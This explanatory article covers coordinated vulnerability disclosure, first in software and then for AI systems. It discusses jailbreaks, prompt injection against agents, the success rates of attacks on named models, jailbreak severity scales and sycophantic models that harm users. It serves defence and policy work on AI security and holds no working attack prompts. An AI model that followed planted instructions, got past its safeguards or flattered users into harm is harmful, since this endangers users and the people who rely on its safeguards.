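# Disclosure, rapid response and regular review of AI vulnerabilities

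## Vulnerability disclosure in software, and how AI systems are protected

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that someone can exploit to cause harm. One example is a way of wording requests that gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer trained it to withhold. In vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds such a weakness tells those who can repair it and, eventually, the public. Developers also keep staff ready to judge and act on reports, and they periodically retest their protections because new attacks and new versions of a model can make them ineffective.

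Most of the vocabulary and most of the evidence about what works come from software security, where people have argued about disclosure for decades. AI developers have adopted many of that field's practices, some of which fit AI badly. To see where, it helps to know how an ordinary software bug gets fixed and how a company protects an AI model that the public is using.

### From discovery to publication

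Suppose a security researcher is testing a program that hospitals use to share scans. She notices that a damaged image file makes it crash, and that with some care she can use the crash to take control of the machine. The flaw she has found is a vulnerability. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is a stripped-down exploit that only shows the problem is real. The researcher is called the finder, and the company that makes the program is called the vendor.

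Someone who finds a software vulnerability can choose to do nothing. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) lists some respectable reasons for this: the finder is busy, the code isn't theirs, or the product is near the end of its life. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University whose staff have handled vulnerability reports since 1988. It describes everything after that first choice as a loop of two questions, what to do with the knowledge and whom else to tell. The loop ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

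A researcher who decides to report a vulnerability needs to know where to send it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains how vendors should provide a reporting channel in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies want every vendor to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, a page that tells outsiders how they may test, what is off limits (planting malware, copying data, knocking a service offline), what a report should contain and where to send it. They advise vendors to keep the reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or leak it by accident.

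The researcher also needs some assurance that the vendor won't sue her, since anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can apply to people who test a system without permission. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Under CISA's sample wording, the vendor treats research within the policy as authorised and promises not to recommend or pursue legal action. If a third party sues, the vendor will make the authorisation known, which is useful but can't prevent the lawsuit.

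Some vendors also run bug bounties, which Security Magazine defines as programmes that pay researchers for valid and impactful findings. A bounty is separate from the reporting channel. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to US civilian agencies, requires a disclosure policy but leaves bounties optional. It notes that a bounty may be open to everyone or only to selected researchers.

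The vendor should acknowledge the report quickly, and CISA suggests doing so within two to three business days. Staff then triage the report, which means checking it, reproducing the fault and ranking its urgency. Engineers write a patch, a change to the program's code that removes the fault. CISA recommends letting the finder check that the patch works, and searching the rest of the product for similar mistakes.

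During this time, the finder and the vendor keep the vulnerability private under an embargo. The policy may fix the embargo's length or leave it open to negotiation. CISA and its partners warn against long embargoes because an attacker might find the same vulnerability independently (rediscovery), and because each person added to the embargo increases the risk of a leak.

The embargo ends when the vendor releases the patch and publishes an advisory, a notice that states how severe the problem is and what customers should do. The vulnerability also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The hospital, the vendor and the maker of the hospital's scanning software can use the number to confirm that they are referring to the same vulnerability. The aim of CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* is for the finder, the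 vendor and the agency to publish at the same time. Some vendors include the fix in a routine update without publishing an advisory. The agencies discourage these silent fixes because customers are much less likely to install an update if they haven't been told what it is for.

A published patch protects only the machines on which someone has installed it, and it also informs attackers, who can study what changed. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes an early case. In October 1988, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a patch for a hole in a file-transfer program. In November and December, intruders used the hole to enter computers at the Mitre Corporation and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre had patched many of its machines, but not the one the intruders reached. Livermore had patched its Berkeley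 machines, but the vendor that made the rest had not yet supplied a fix.

The exposure window is the time from when a flaw can first be exploited until users are protected from it. Its length depends heavily on the kind of product. CERT/CC point out that a company that runs its software on its own servers can often fix it quickly for most customers. A device installed in someone's wall may have to be physically replaced, or may never be fixed.

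### The Morris worm and the first emergency response team

An emergency that same autumn led to the creation of CERT/CC. On 2 November 1988, a program written by a Cornell graduate student and later known as the Morris worm began copying itself between computers on the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 machines. The press reported that about 6,000 machines were infected. GAO traced that figure to an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected, which someone had then scaled up to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked around thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely. The worm destroyed no files, but it used up processing time and the time of the staff who had to clean up.

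Poor communication and slow patches hampered the response more than the worm's code did. Users who spotted the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but also cut them off from news of the repair. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no expert on site who could choose between them. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Berkeley posted a repair within two days, but more than a month later several vendors had reportedly still not supplied one. Officials at one large vendor told GAO that patches came slowly because the company sold several kinds of computer, each with several versions of the operating system, so a single repair required about a dozen patches, and it had to screen every one for new holes.

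Two computer scientists at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, led the improvised response. Within days they wrote a memo asking for a standing team, staffed around the clock. DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon in mid-November, less than two weeks after the outbreak. It had five core members and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to give orders. Its founders expected it to be one of many teams; Scherlis later told Communications of the ACM that nobody would have trusted a single team enough. In 1990 an international forum began linking the teams that had formed. Carnegie Mellon now also has a response team for AI.

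### Three policies, and what disclosure does to vendors

A finder can stay silent, publish at once, or tell the vendor first and publish later. Each policy has a serious case behind it.

The argument for keeping a vulnerability secret is that attackers cannot use it unless they know about it. If nobody discloses it, it may go unused until the product is retired, whereas publication reveals it to everyone. The argument is strongest when the vulnerability cannot be fixed. It depends on nobody else finding the vulnerability, and there is little evidence either way. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that data on the results of secrecy are hard to find because the vulnerabilities are hidden by definition. A less strict form of secrecy is for the vendor to fix the product and tell only its own customers. This can work if the vendor can reach all of them, which is rarely practical for widely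 used or open-source software.

Immediate publication, which its supporters call full disclosure, usually includes a working exploit, and some finders give the vendor no warning. The best argument for it is that users are already in danger and can't protect themselves from a vulnerability they don't know about. Once they know, they can switch the product off, add other defences, buy something else or demand that the vendor act. CERT/CC add that other researchers can reproduce the finding, which a vaguer notice may not allow. The drawback is that attackers also get the details before a patch exists.

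In coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, the finder of a flaw first reports it to whoever can fix it and publishes it later, on terms known in advance. If this goes well, attackers learn of the flaw at about the time users receive the patch. A vendor under no pressure can ignore a report, so finders commonly set a deadline for publication, usually 90 days. When several vendors have the same flaw, a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report to all of them. Even after publishing the flaw, the finder may withhold the exploit for a while to slow attackers down while people install the patch.

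Much of the disagreement over these policies is about how often a second party finds the same vulnerability, and whether vendors fix vulnerabilities without the prospect of publicity. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied something close to the second question in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website that tracked vulnerabilities, to measure how public disclosure of a vulnerability changes the time a vendor takes to release a patch.

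They used a hazard model, a statistical method for waiting times. The hazard on a given day is the rate at which vendors who have not yet released a patch release one that day:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here f(t) is the density of patch releases at time t, and F(t) is the share of vulnerabilities patched by then. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure multiplies this rate by nearly 2.5. As a hypothetical example, if a vendor has a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day without disclosure, the average wait is 100 days. Multiplying that chance by 2.5 reduces the average wait to 40 days.

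They also found that vendors respond faster to more severe vulnerabilities, that open-source vendors respond faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors respond more slowly when the disclosure does not come from CERT/CC. The last result may mean that it matters who publishes, but there are other possible explanations, such as CERT/CC choosing the more important cases. A second public data set gave consistent results.

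This is decent evidence that publicity prompts vendors to release patches, but weaker evidence about what finders should do. Disclosure was not randomly assigned, so some of the effect could come from people choosing to publish when a patch was nearly ready. The outcome measured is also only the release of a patch, not how many users installed it or how many attackers exploited the vulnerability first. A finder could accept the result and still think that threatening to publish on a known date provides most of the benefit at less risk, which is roughly the assumption behind coordinated disclosure.

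### The layers of a deployed AI system

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually uses several safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving harmful help. These safeguards differ in how they work and how quickly the company can change them.

The core of an AI system is the trained model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights using enormous quantities of text until the model's output resembles what its developers want. The model also learns a good deal that its developers might prefer it not to know, because dangerous facts appear in the same sources as harmless ones.

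In refusal training, which comes next, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. This changes the same weights, so the safeguard is part of the model and is copied along with it. The training makes refusal likely but generally does not erase the underlying knowledge, so a request in an unexpected form may still bring out the answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks work for a narrow set of requests, but a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful ones, so it is more serious.

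Many developers add classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be for the system to block something. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as chemistry students. Engineers can retrain or replace a classifier without changing the main model, so this layer is an obvious place for a quick repair.

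Account monitoring covers longer periods of use. A single question about a toxin may be harmless, but forty rewordings of it from one account in an evening could be an attempt to get around the system's safeguards. The company's staff use software to help find such patterns and can warn or ban the user. They often act only after the system has given a harmful answer, and a banned user may return under another name.

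An agent is a model with access to tools that let it, for example, search the web, read and send email, run code or make purchases. A failure in an agent can therefore move money or delete files, as well as produce bad text. Developers limit which tools an agent may use, and may require a person to confirm the riskier steps. Tools also make prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows that text as an instruction. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, but is more often the victim of prompt injection and may never see the planted text. The weakness is hard to remove because the model receives instructions and other material as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

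Developers look for such weaknesses through red teaming, in which staff or invited outsiders attack the system so that the developer can fix what they find. A red team does much the same work as an independent finder, but it has permission and knows where to send the results.

All of these layers are present only when the company runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user with modest skill can often train it away. Classifiers and monitoring are present only if the person running the model adds them. The developer can't recall the copies, so flaws in an open-weight model are harder to repair than flaws in a hosted one, which the company can fix centrally.

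### Where AI flaws depart from software bugs

AI products contain ordinary software, with ordinary bugs. If a chatbot's website shows one customer another customer's messages, the procedure for the hospital program applies unchanged. CERT/CC describes AI systems as having all the traditional problems, plus others that arise from the training algorithms, the training data, the models and the way people use them. The procedure for ordinary software works less well for these additional problems.

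An AI model's behaviour varies between runs. The model usually chooses each word partly at random from likely candidates, so the same input may produce a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. The hospital vendor can open the damaged file and watch the program crash, but someone checking a jailbreak that works one time in ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only refusals in five attempts, and might well close the report as a mistake.

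For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at the main AI developers. The developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. The name "Claude", for example, covers several families, versions and modes of Anthropic's model, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

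A software patch corrects a known mistake in a known place, but an unwanted answer from an AI model arises from a vast number of weights acting together, and no engineer can point to the one to delete. The developer can train the model further or put a classifier in front of it. Both make the bad behaviour rarer, but they may also disturb behaviour that was fine before. It can also be unclear whether there is a mistake at all. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy, and a finder and a developer can easily disagree about what the implicit policy is.

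Finally, one attack may work on several companies' models, probably in part because the companies train similar kinds of model with similar methods on overlapping text. Longpre and colleagues call the underlying weaknesses universal flaws. Researchers had repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that involved more than one developer. The researchers often had to report to several places, each with its own form, because recipients of AI flaw reports do not by default pass them on to anyone else.

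CERT/CC ran into an extreme version of this problem. They published a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights, can misclassify inputs crafted to fool them. They then had to ask whom to coordinate with. The inventors of the method had not put it into any product. The people who had were too many to list, and it was hard to tell from outside which products contained such a classifier. CERT/CC concluded that the usual arrangement, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit at least some flaws in AI. A finder with a jailbreak for five companies' models faces a smaller version of the same difficulty. Each additional company she tells makes a leak more likely, but the users of any company she leaves out stay exposed when the details become public.

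## What counts as an AI vulnerability and how severe it is

A finder has to work out what kind of problem she has found before she can decide whom to tell, because most reporting channels accept only some kinds. They sort reports using four terms (flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident) that come from different professions and have overlapping meanings.

### Four overlapping terms

Longpre and colleagues collected definitions of all four words for FLARE-AI, the reporting tool they built. "Flaw" is the broadest. A flaw allows someone to breach a policy on safety, security or any other undesirable effect of using the system. It need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations".

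The remaining two words, hazard and vulnerability, share one definition, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Longpre and colleagues separate them only by who uses them. Safety engineers say hazard, and security professionals say vulnerability when they discuss threats to software. The professions' concerns distinguish the words better than the definition does. A safety engineer worries about a bolt that rusts through by itself, and a security professional worries about someone loosening it. On that understanding, a vulnerability needs someone to exploit it, while a hazard can do damage without an attacker.

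The definition of "incident" also overlaps with that of "flaw", because a policy violation is enough to count as an incident. Under a literal reading, a tester who gets a chatbot to give one forbidden answer has both found a flaw and caused an incident. Most people would reserve "incident" for something that happened outside a test.

This matters because reporting channels accept or reject reports by label. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, four took only vulnerabilities, three took only some kind of incident, one took vulnerabilities and hazards, and four took vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents (one of them with restrictions on incidents). Among the AI companies' own forms, Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's took only vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's other form took only safety incidents. A model's bad tendency seems to fit none of these company forms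 if it has not yet hurt anyone and no attacker would bother to exploit it.

### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, sets out how the nonprofit handles problems its staff find while evaluating AI systems. It divides these problems into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

A security vulnerability has to be reproducible and meet three conditions:

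- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift, which means help they would otherwise lack.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly apply it.

Ordinary software holes generally count as AI vulnerabilities. So does what Transluce calls a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses connected with offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Most other problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioural flaws, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. The last example shows that behavioural flaws are not necessarily less harmful than vulnerabilities.

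The requirement that a fix exists makes more sense as a rule about secrecy than as a measure of severity, since it depends on what engineers can currently repair and not on how dangerous the problem is. An embargo gives developers time to work on a fix, so there is no reason to wait if nobody can make one. Taken strictly, though, the requirement would exclude a universal jailbreak of an open-weight model from the security category, because the developer can't recall the copies. Transluce addresses this with an exception that lets its staff withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially where nobody could feasibly patch the system.

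OpenAI's (2025) policy on assigning CVE numbers covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. These are the traditional concerns of information security, which aims to stop outsiders from reading private data, altering it or taking systems offline. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and policy bypasses. OpenAI still calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities" but asks people to report them through other channels. Transluce, by contrast, treats a universal jailbreak as a security vulnerability.

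A CVE number helps customers work out which copies of a program need a patch, but a jailbreak of a hosted model has no customer copies to track. OpenAI generally does not reserve numbers for faults on its own servers either, so the exclusion does not necessarily mean that it dismisses jailbreaks. Without a number, though, two companies have no standard way to check that they are discussing the same jailbreak.

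### What the label means for a finder

When an outsider's report falls within OpenAI's policy, the company aims to acknowledge it within three business days. It investigates, asks the reporter to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and then coordinates a publication date with them. It will credit them publicly if they ask, and may pay them if they used its bounty programme. OpenAI offers none of this under the policy to people who report jailbreaks.

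Reporting a jailbreak may also carry legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks the developers' usage policies. If a company has excluded jailbreaks from its security channel, its safe harbour may not clearly protect the person who reports one. Both are campaigning for better channels, but they have direct experience of the present ones. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

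Transluce's policy treats its own staff as the finders, and whether a flaw is labelled a security vulnerability or behavioural mostly determines how long they wait to publish. They generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, they will generally not delay publication for more than 60 days after that, unless both sides agree to wait. For a behavioural flaw, they decide case by case, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. Publishing at once might help consumers choose a safer product. The behavioural label therefore gives Transluce more freedom to publish, whereas an outsider reporting a flaw to OpenAI mostly loses promises because of it.

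### Four cases

Suppose someone finds a wording that makes a shop's chatbot swear at him. This is a flaw, since the developer presumably has a policy against it, perhaps an unwritten one. It is not a security vulnerability under Transluce's conditions, because it gives a malicious person nothing of value, and OpenAI excludes it as a jailbreak. But the rude answer may only reflect what the finder happened to ask for. If the same wording would also have produced instructions for attacking a hospital, the vulnerability is serious even though the demonstration is trivial. Whoever checks the report has to test what else the technique can make the chatbot do before giving it low priority.

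A universal jailbreak that reaches biological or cyber content is the easiest case to classify. It is both a flaw and a vulnerability, and Transluce names it as a security matter. It is also realistic. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Withstanding one test does not make a model immune, however, and a few days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

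A vulnerability can go unhandled even when people agree it is serious. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the address the company gives for "model issues", which it excludes from its bounty programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply.

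An agent that obeys planted instructions in half of all attempts has a vulnerability under any definition, because an outsider can exploit it to steal data or money. It is harder to classify under the two policies. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes model behaviour, which is the cause here, but includes loss of confidentiality, which may be the result. The policy does not mention prompt injection, and a finder could argue it either way. Under Transluce's conditions, the argument would be about what counts as a fix. The developer can't fix the model itself, but tighter limits on the agent's tools might qualify.

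"Half of all attempts" also needs a denominator. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of its own safety tests, includes prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

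1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

Nemotron's 94.3% corresponds to a success rate of about 17% per attack. An agent that fell for half of all single attacks would be compromised within 15 attacks more than 99.99% of the time. These conversions are rough because real attacks differ in quality and are not independent. Still, they show why a finder who reports "a 50% success rate" should say how many attempts each trial allowed.

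The last case is a model whose flattery harms its users, perhaps by agreeing with a sick man that he should stop his treatment. This tendency is a flaw and a hazard, and it leads to an incident if the man is harmed. It involves no attacker and is not a vulnerability in the narrow sense. Transluce lists sycophancy as a behavioural flaw. Developers sometimes act on such problems, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025, but the CVE process was not designed for them.

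### Why the standard software score fits jailbreaks badly

After deciding what a report describes, a developer has to decide how severe the problem is. Software companies usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams, maintains the system.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out four groups of measurements, called Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. People usually quote the Base score, which describes qualities of the vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users' environments. It depends on how hard the attack is (for example, whether it works over a network, needs a login or requires a user to click something) and how much a successful attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Threat and Environmental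 groups adjust the result for what attackers are doing and for the customer's own circumstances.

A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions may cause none of the harms that CVSS measures. The company's servers keep running, no private data leaks and nothing on the system changes. If the scorer enters "none" for every kind of impact, the score is 0, however easy the attack is. The scorer could argue that the jailbreak damages the integrity of the model's behaviour, but the score would then depend on how broadly they define "integrity".

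The assumption that the basic qualities are constant also fails. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a hole in a very widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been extraordinarily valuable to an attacker. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today adds nothing, because every scanner detects the hole.

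Severity also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 essay by a security practitioner, compares a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act by itself on a company's live infrastructure. The same technique could be far more dangerous in the second case. CVSS lets customers adjust for this in the Environmental group, but the essay says most organisations never did so for software and are unlikely to do better with AI.

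CVSS has a mixed record even with software. It describes how bad a vulnerability could be but gives little indication of whether anyone will exploit it. Security teams therefore combine it with other evidence, including EPSS, which estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA now sets federal agencies' repair deadlines using a decision framework instead of CVSS. EPSS estimates are tied to CVE numbers, which jailbreaks generally don't have, so developers can't apply EPSS directly to jailbreaks either.

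### What to measure instead

Most attempts to grade jailbreaks start with how much they help an attacker beyond what he already has available. If a search engine or a freely downloadable model would help him as much, the jailbreak adds little. Anthropic gives a jailbreak a lower rating when only a few of the model's many answers work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick them out.

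Breadth is the range of harmful tasks that one technique unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three grades of breadth, from minor jailbreaks through narrow harmful ones to universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets past a classifier only on requests that the company had blocked out of caution and that were probably harmless.

Breadth can also mean the number of companies affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, combines both senses:

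Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models that are affected. RT measures how well the technique carries over to other subjects, and FD measures how closely the output delivers the dangerous content. A technique that works on every tested model earns 4 points out of 10 from BV and BM alone, regardless of what it produces. That is reasonable for ranking techniques, which is 0DIN's purpose for the score, but it would overrate the danger of the swearing chatbot.

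Skill is the expertise an attacker needs. This may include knowledge of language models, to get an answer from the model, and knowledge of hacking, to use that answer. A jailbreak may require a lot of one and little of the other.

Reliability is how often the technique works, and its importance depends on the kind of attack. A user whose jailbreak works one time in ten needs ten tries on average, which may take a few minutes, so low reliability is weak protection unless account monitoring detects the repeated attempts. With prompt injection, the attacker may plant text once on a page that a thousand agents read. Lowering the success rate from 50% to 2% would then reduce the number of victims from about 500 to about 20.

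The number of people exposed matters most when there is no attacker. If 100 million people use a model and its flattery seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, 1,000 people are seriously harmed. That harm would score zero on a severity scale based on what an attacker gains.

### The joint severity framework

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for cyber defence. The announcement followed the suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak whose severity was disputed. Anthropic argued that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which findings were most urgent or for governments to decide when to act.

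The draft has been public since early July. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The scorer marks a jailbreak on four axes: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. If capability gain is zero, the result is CJS-0 whatever the other axes. Otherwise she adds the four marks to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if the marks are roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that gives ten times as much help on ten times as many tasks would then be about a hundred times worse.

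Staff can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if it is more dangerous in combination with another open finding, or if no near-term mitigation exists. Under Transluce's policy, by contrast, the lack of a feasible fix is grounds for treating a problem as behavioural. The two rules are compatible because Transluce is deciding whether secrecy serves a purpose, while Anthropic is judging how severe the problem is. But a developer who used Transluce's categories to set priorities would misjudge the urgency of some of the worst problems.

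In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes the resemblance to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that one came from the other. The Forum scores four factors from 0 to 3:

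| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or models already offer as much | The model performs attacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
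| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Neither scale is an established standard. Anthropic proposes to use its draft to decide its own responses. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the work, which suggests that few had done so. The Forum invited comments on its version until 21 December, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also intends to test the scale against different jailbreaks.

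Two of the four cases can be ranked on these scales. Under the Forum's definitions, a universal jailbreak that lets a novice use a highly capable model both to write malware and to find new software vulnerabilities scores 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope and 3 for ease of deployment. If it took a specialist with privileged access to find it, and she has told only the developer, it scores 0 for ease of discovery, for a total of 9 out of 12. If she posts it online, the total rises to 12. Anthropic's own worked examples give a similar result. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

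The jailbreak that produces only rude text gets the lowest rating on both scales, even if it is very easy to find and use, because its capability gain is zero. A universal jailbreak of a weak model could also get the lowest rating if the model is no better at hacking than tools anyone can download. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but should be handled under ordinary policies and security ratings.

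The other two cases don't fit these scales well. A hijacked agent gives the attacker the victim's access to email or money, which is not the expertise that capability gain measures, and the flattering model has no attacker to score. Both scales also cover only cyber misuse, so the biological half of the universal jailbreak needs a separate rubric. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers poisoned training data and misaligned agents. It was at version 0.8 in July 2026. A Resilient Cyber essay describes OWASP as the natural home for a common scale, though its writer discloses being a founding member of the project.

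### Who does the grading

If severity is measured by capability gain over what is already available, a new jailbreak will score low when many models have weak safeguards. For example, if an attacker can jailbreak one capable model for under $300, a jailbreak of a second, equally capable model gives him little he couldn't already get. The worst-protected model ends up setting the baseline for everyone, and each developer can correctly say that its own lapse made little difference. I still think this marginal comparison is the right one for deciding which report to work on first, but it is a poor way to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

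The companies also do most of the grading themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often use rubrics that finders can't see, and that a top-severity finding at one company might be rated minor at another. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to underrate the severity of a successful one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and, ideally, to let an independent expert hear appeals. Outsiders can, however, check a relative measure by repeating the comparison. When Anthropic argued that the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension was minor, it named the weaker models that had reproduced the same results, so anyone with access to those models could check.

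### Whether behavioural flaws belong in a security process

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong place for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the reporting tools inside its products. The idea behind this is sensible, since security teams work on discrete faults that an engineer can reproduce, repair and close, and a model's tendency to flatter is not that kind of fault. Product staff, psychologists and the people who train the model may all have to agree on what the right behaviour would be. An embargo would also do little good, because attackers would gain little from learning that a chatbot is too agreeable, while its users would benefit from knowing.

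Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise for jailbreaks. They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. When they tried Google's reporting tools, they could report a single bad answer but could not describe a jailbreak method, and they had no guarantee of a response. Someone who finds a jailbreak and faces these obstacles may give up or post it publicly.

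Their argument is stronger on jailbreaks. Coordinated disclosure needs an attacker, a party who can reduce the danger and a good reason for temporary secrecy, and a dangerous jailbreak has all three. A lasting fix may take years, but that is no reason to delay a classifier that blocks the known technique. Google's reasoning is much stronger for flattery and similar tendencies, but it only justifies sending those reports to different staff and publishing them sooner, not leaving them unanswered.

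Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents through one form. The form starts with a few questions to classify the problem, then shows only the fields that apply. Finders therefore don't have to choose the right channel before they have described the problem. But they still have to make the first classification, and someone who has only seen a chatbot swear may not know what else the same prompt could make it do.

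## Reporting a flaw to an AI developer

Once a finder roughly understands a flaw, she has to report it to someone who can act on it. Many reports fail at this stage. Some companies publish no address for reports. Others have one that she never hears about, or don't accept reports of the kind of flaw she found. Even if she finds the right form, she may decide that it is too long or that she can't accept its terms.

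### How many AI companies can receive a report

More than a third of 264 AI vendors had no public way to receive a report, according to Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm, rather than rely on companies' own descriptions, because many firms advertise AI that they barely use.

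Researchers looked for a way to report flaws to each of 264 vendors. They checked for a security.txt file (a small file on a website that lists where to report security problems), then searched bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and then used ordinary search engines. They found that 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. They found no channel for the other 96 vendors (36%), though about a quarter of these published some information about their security.

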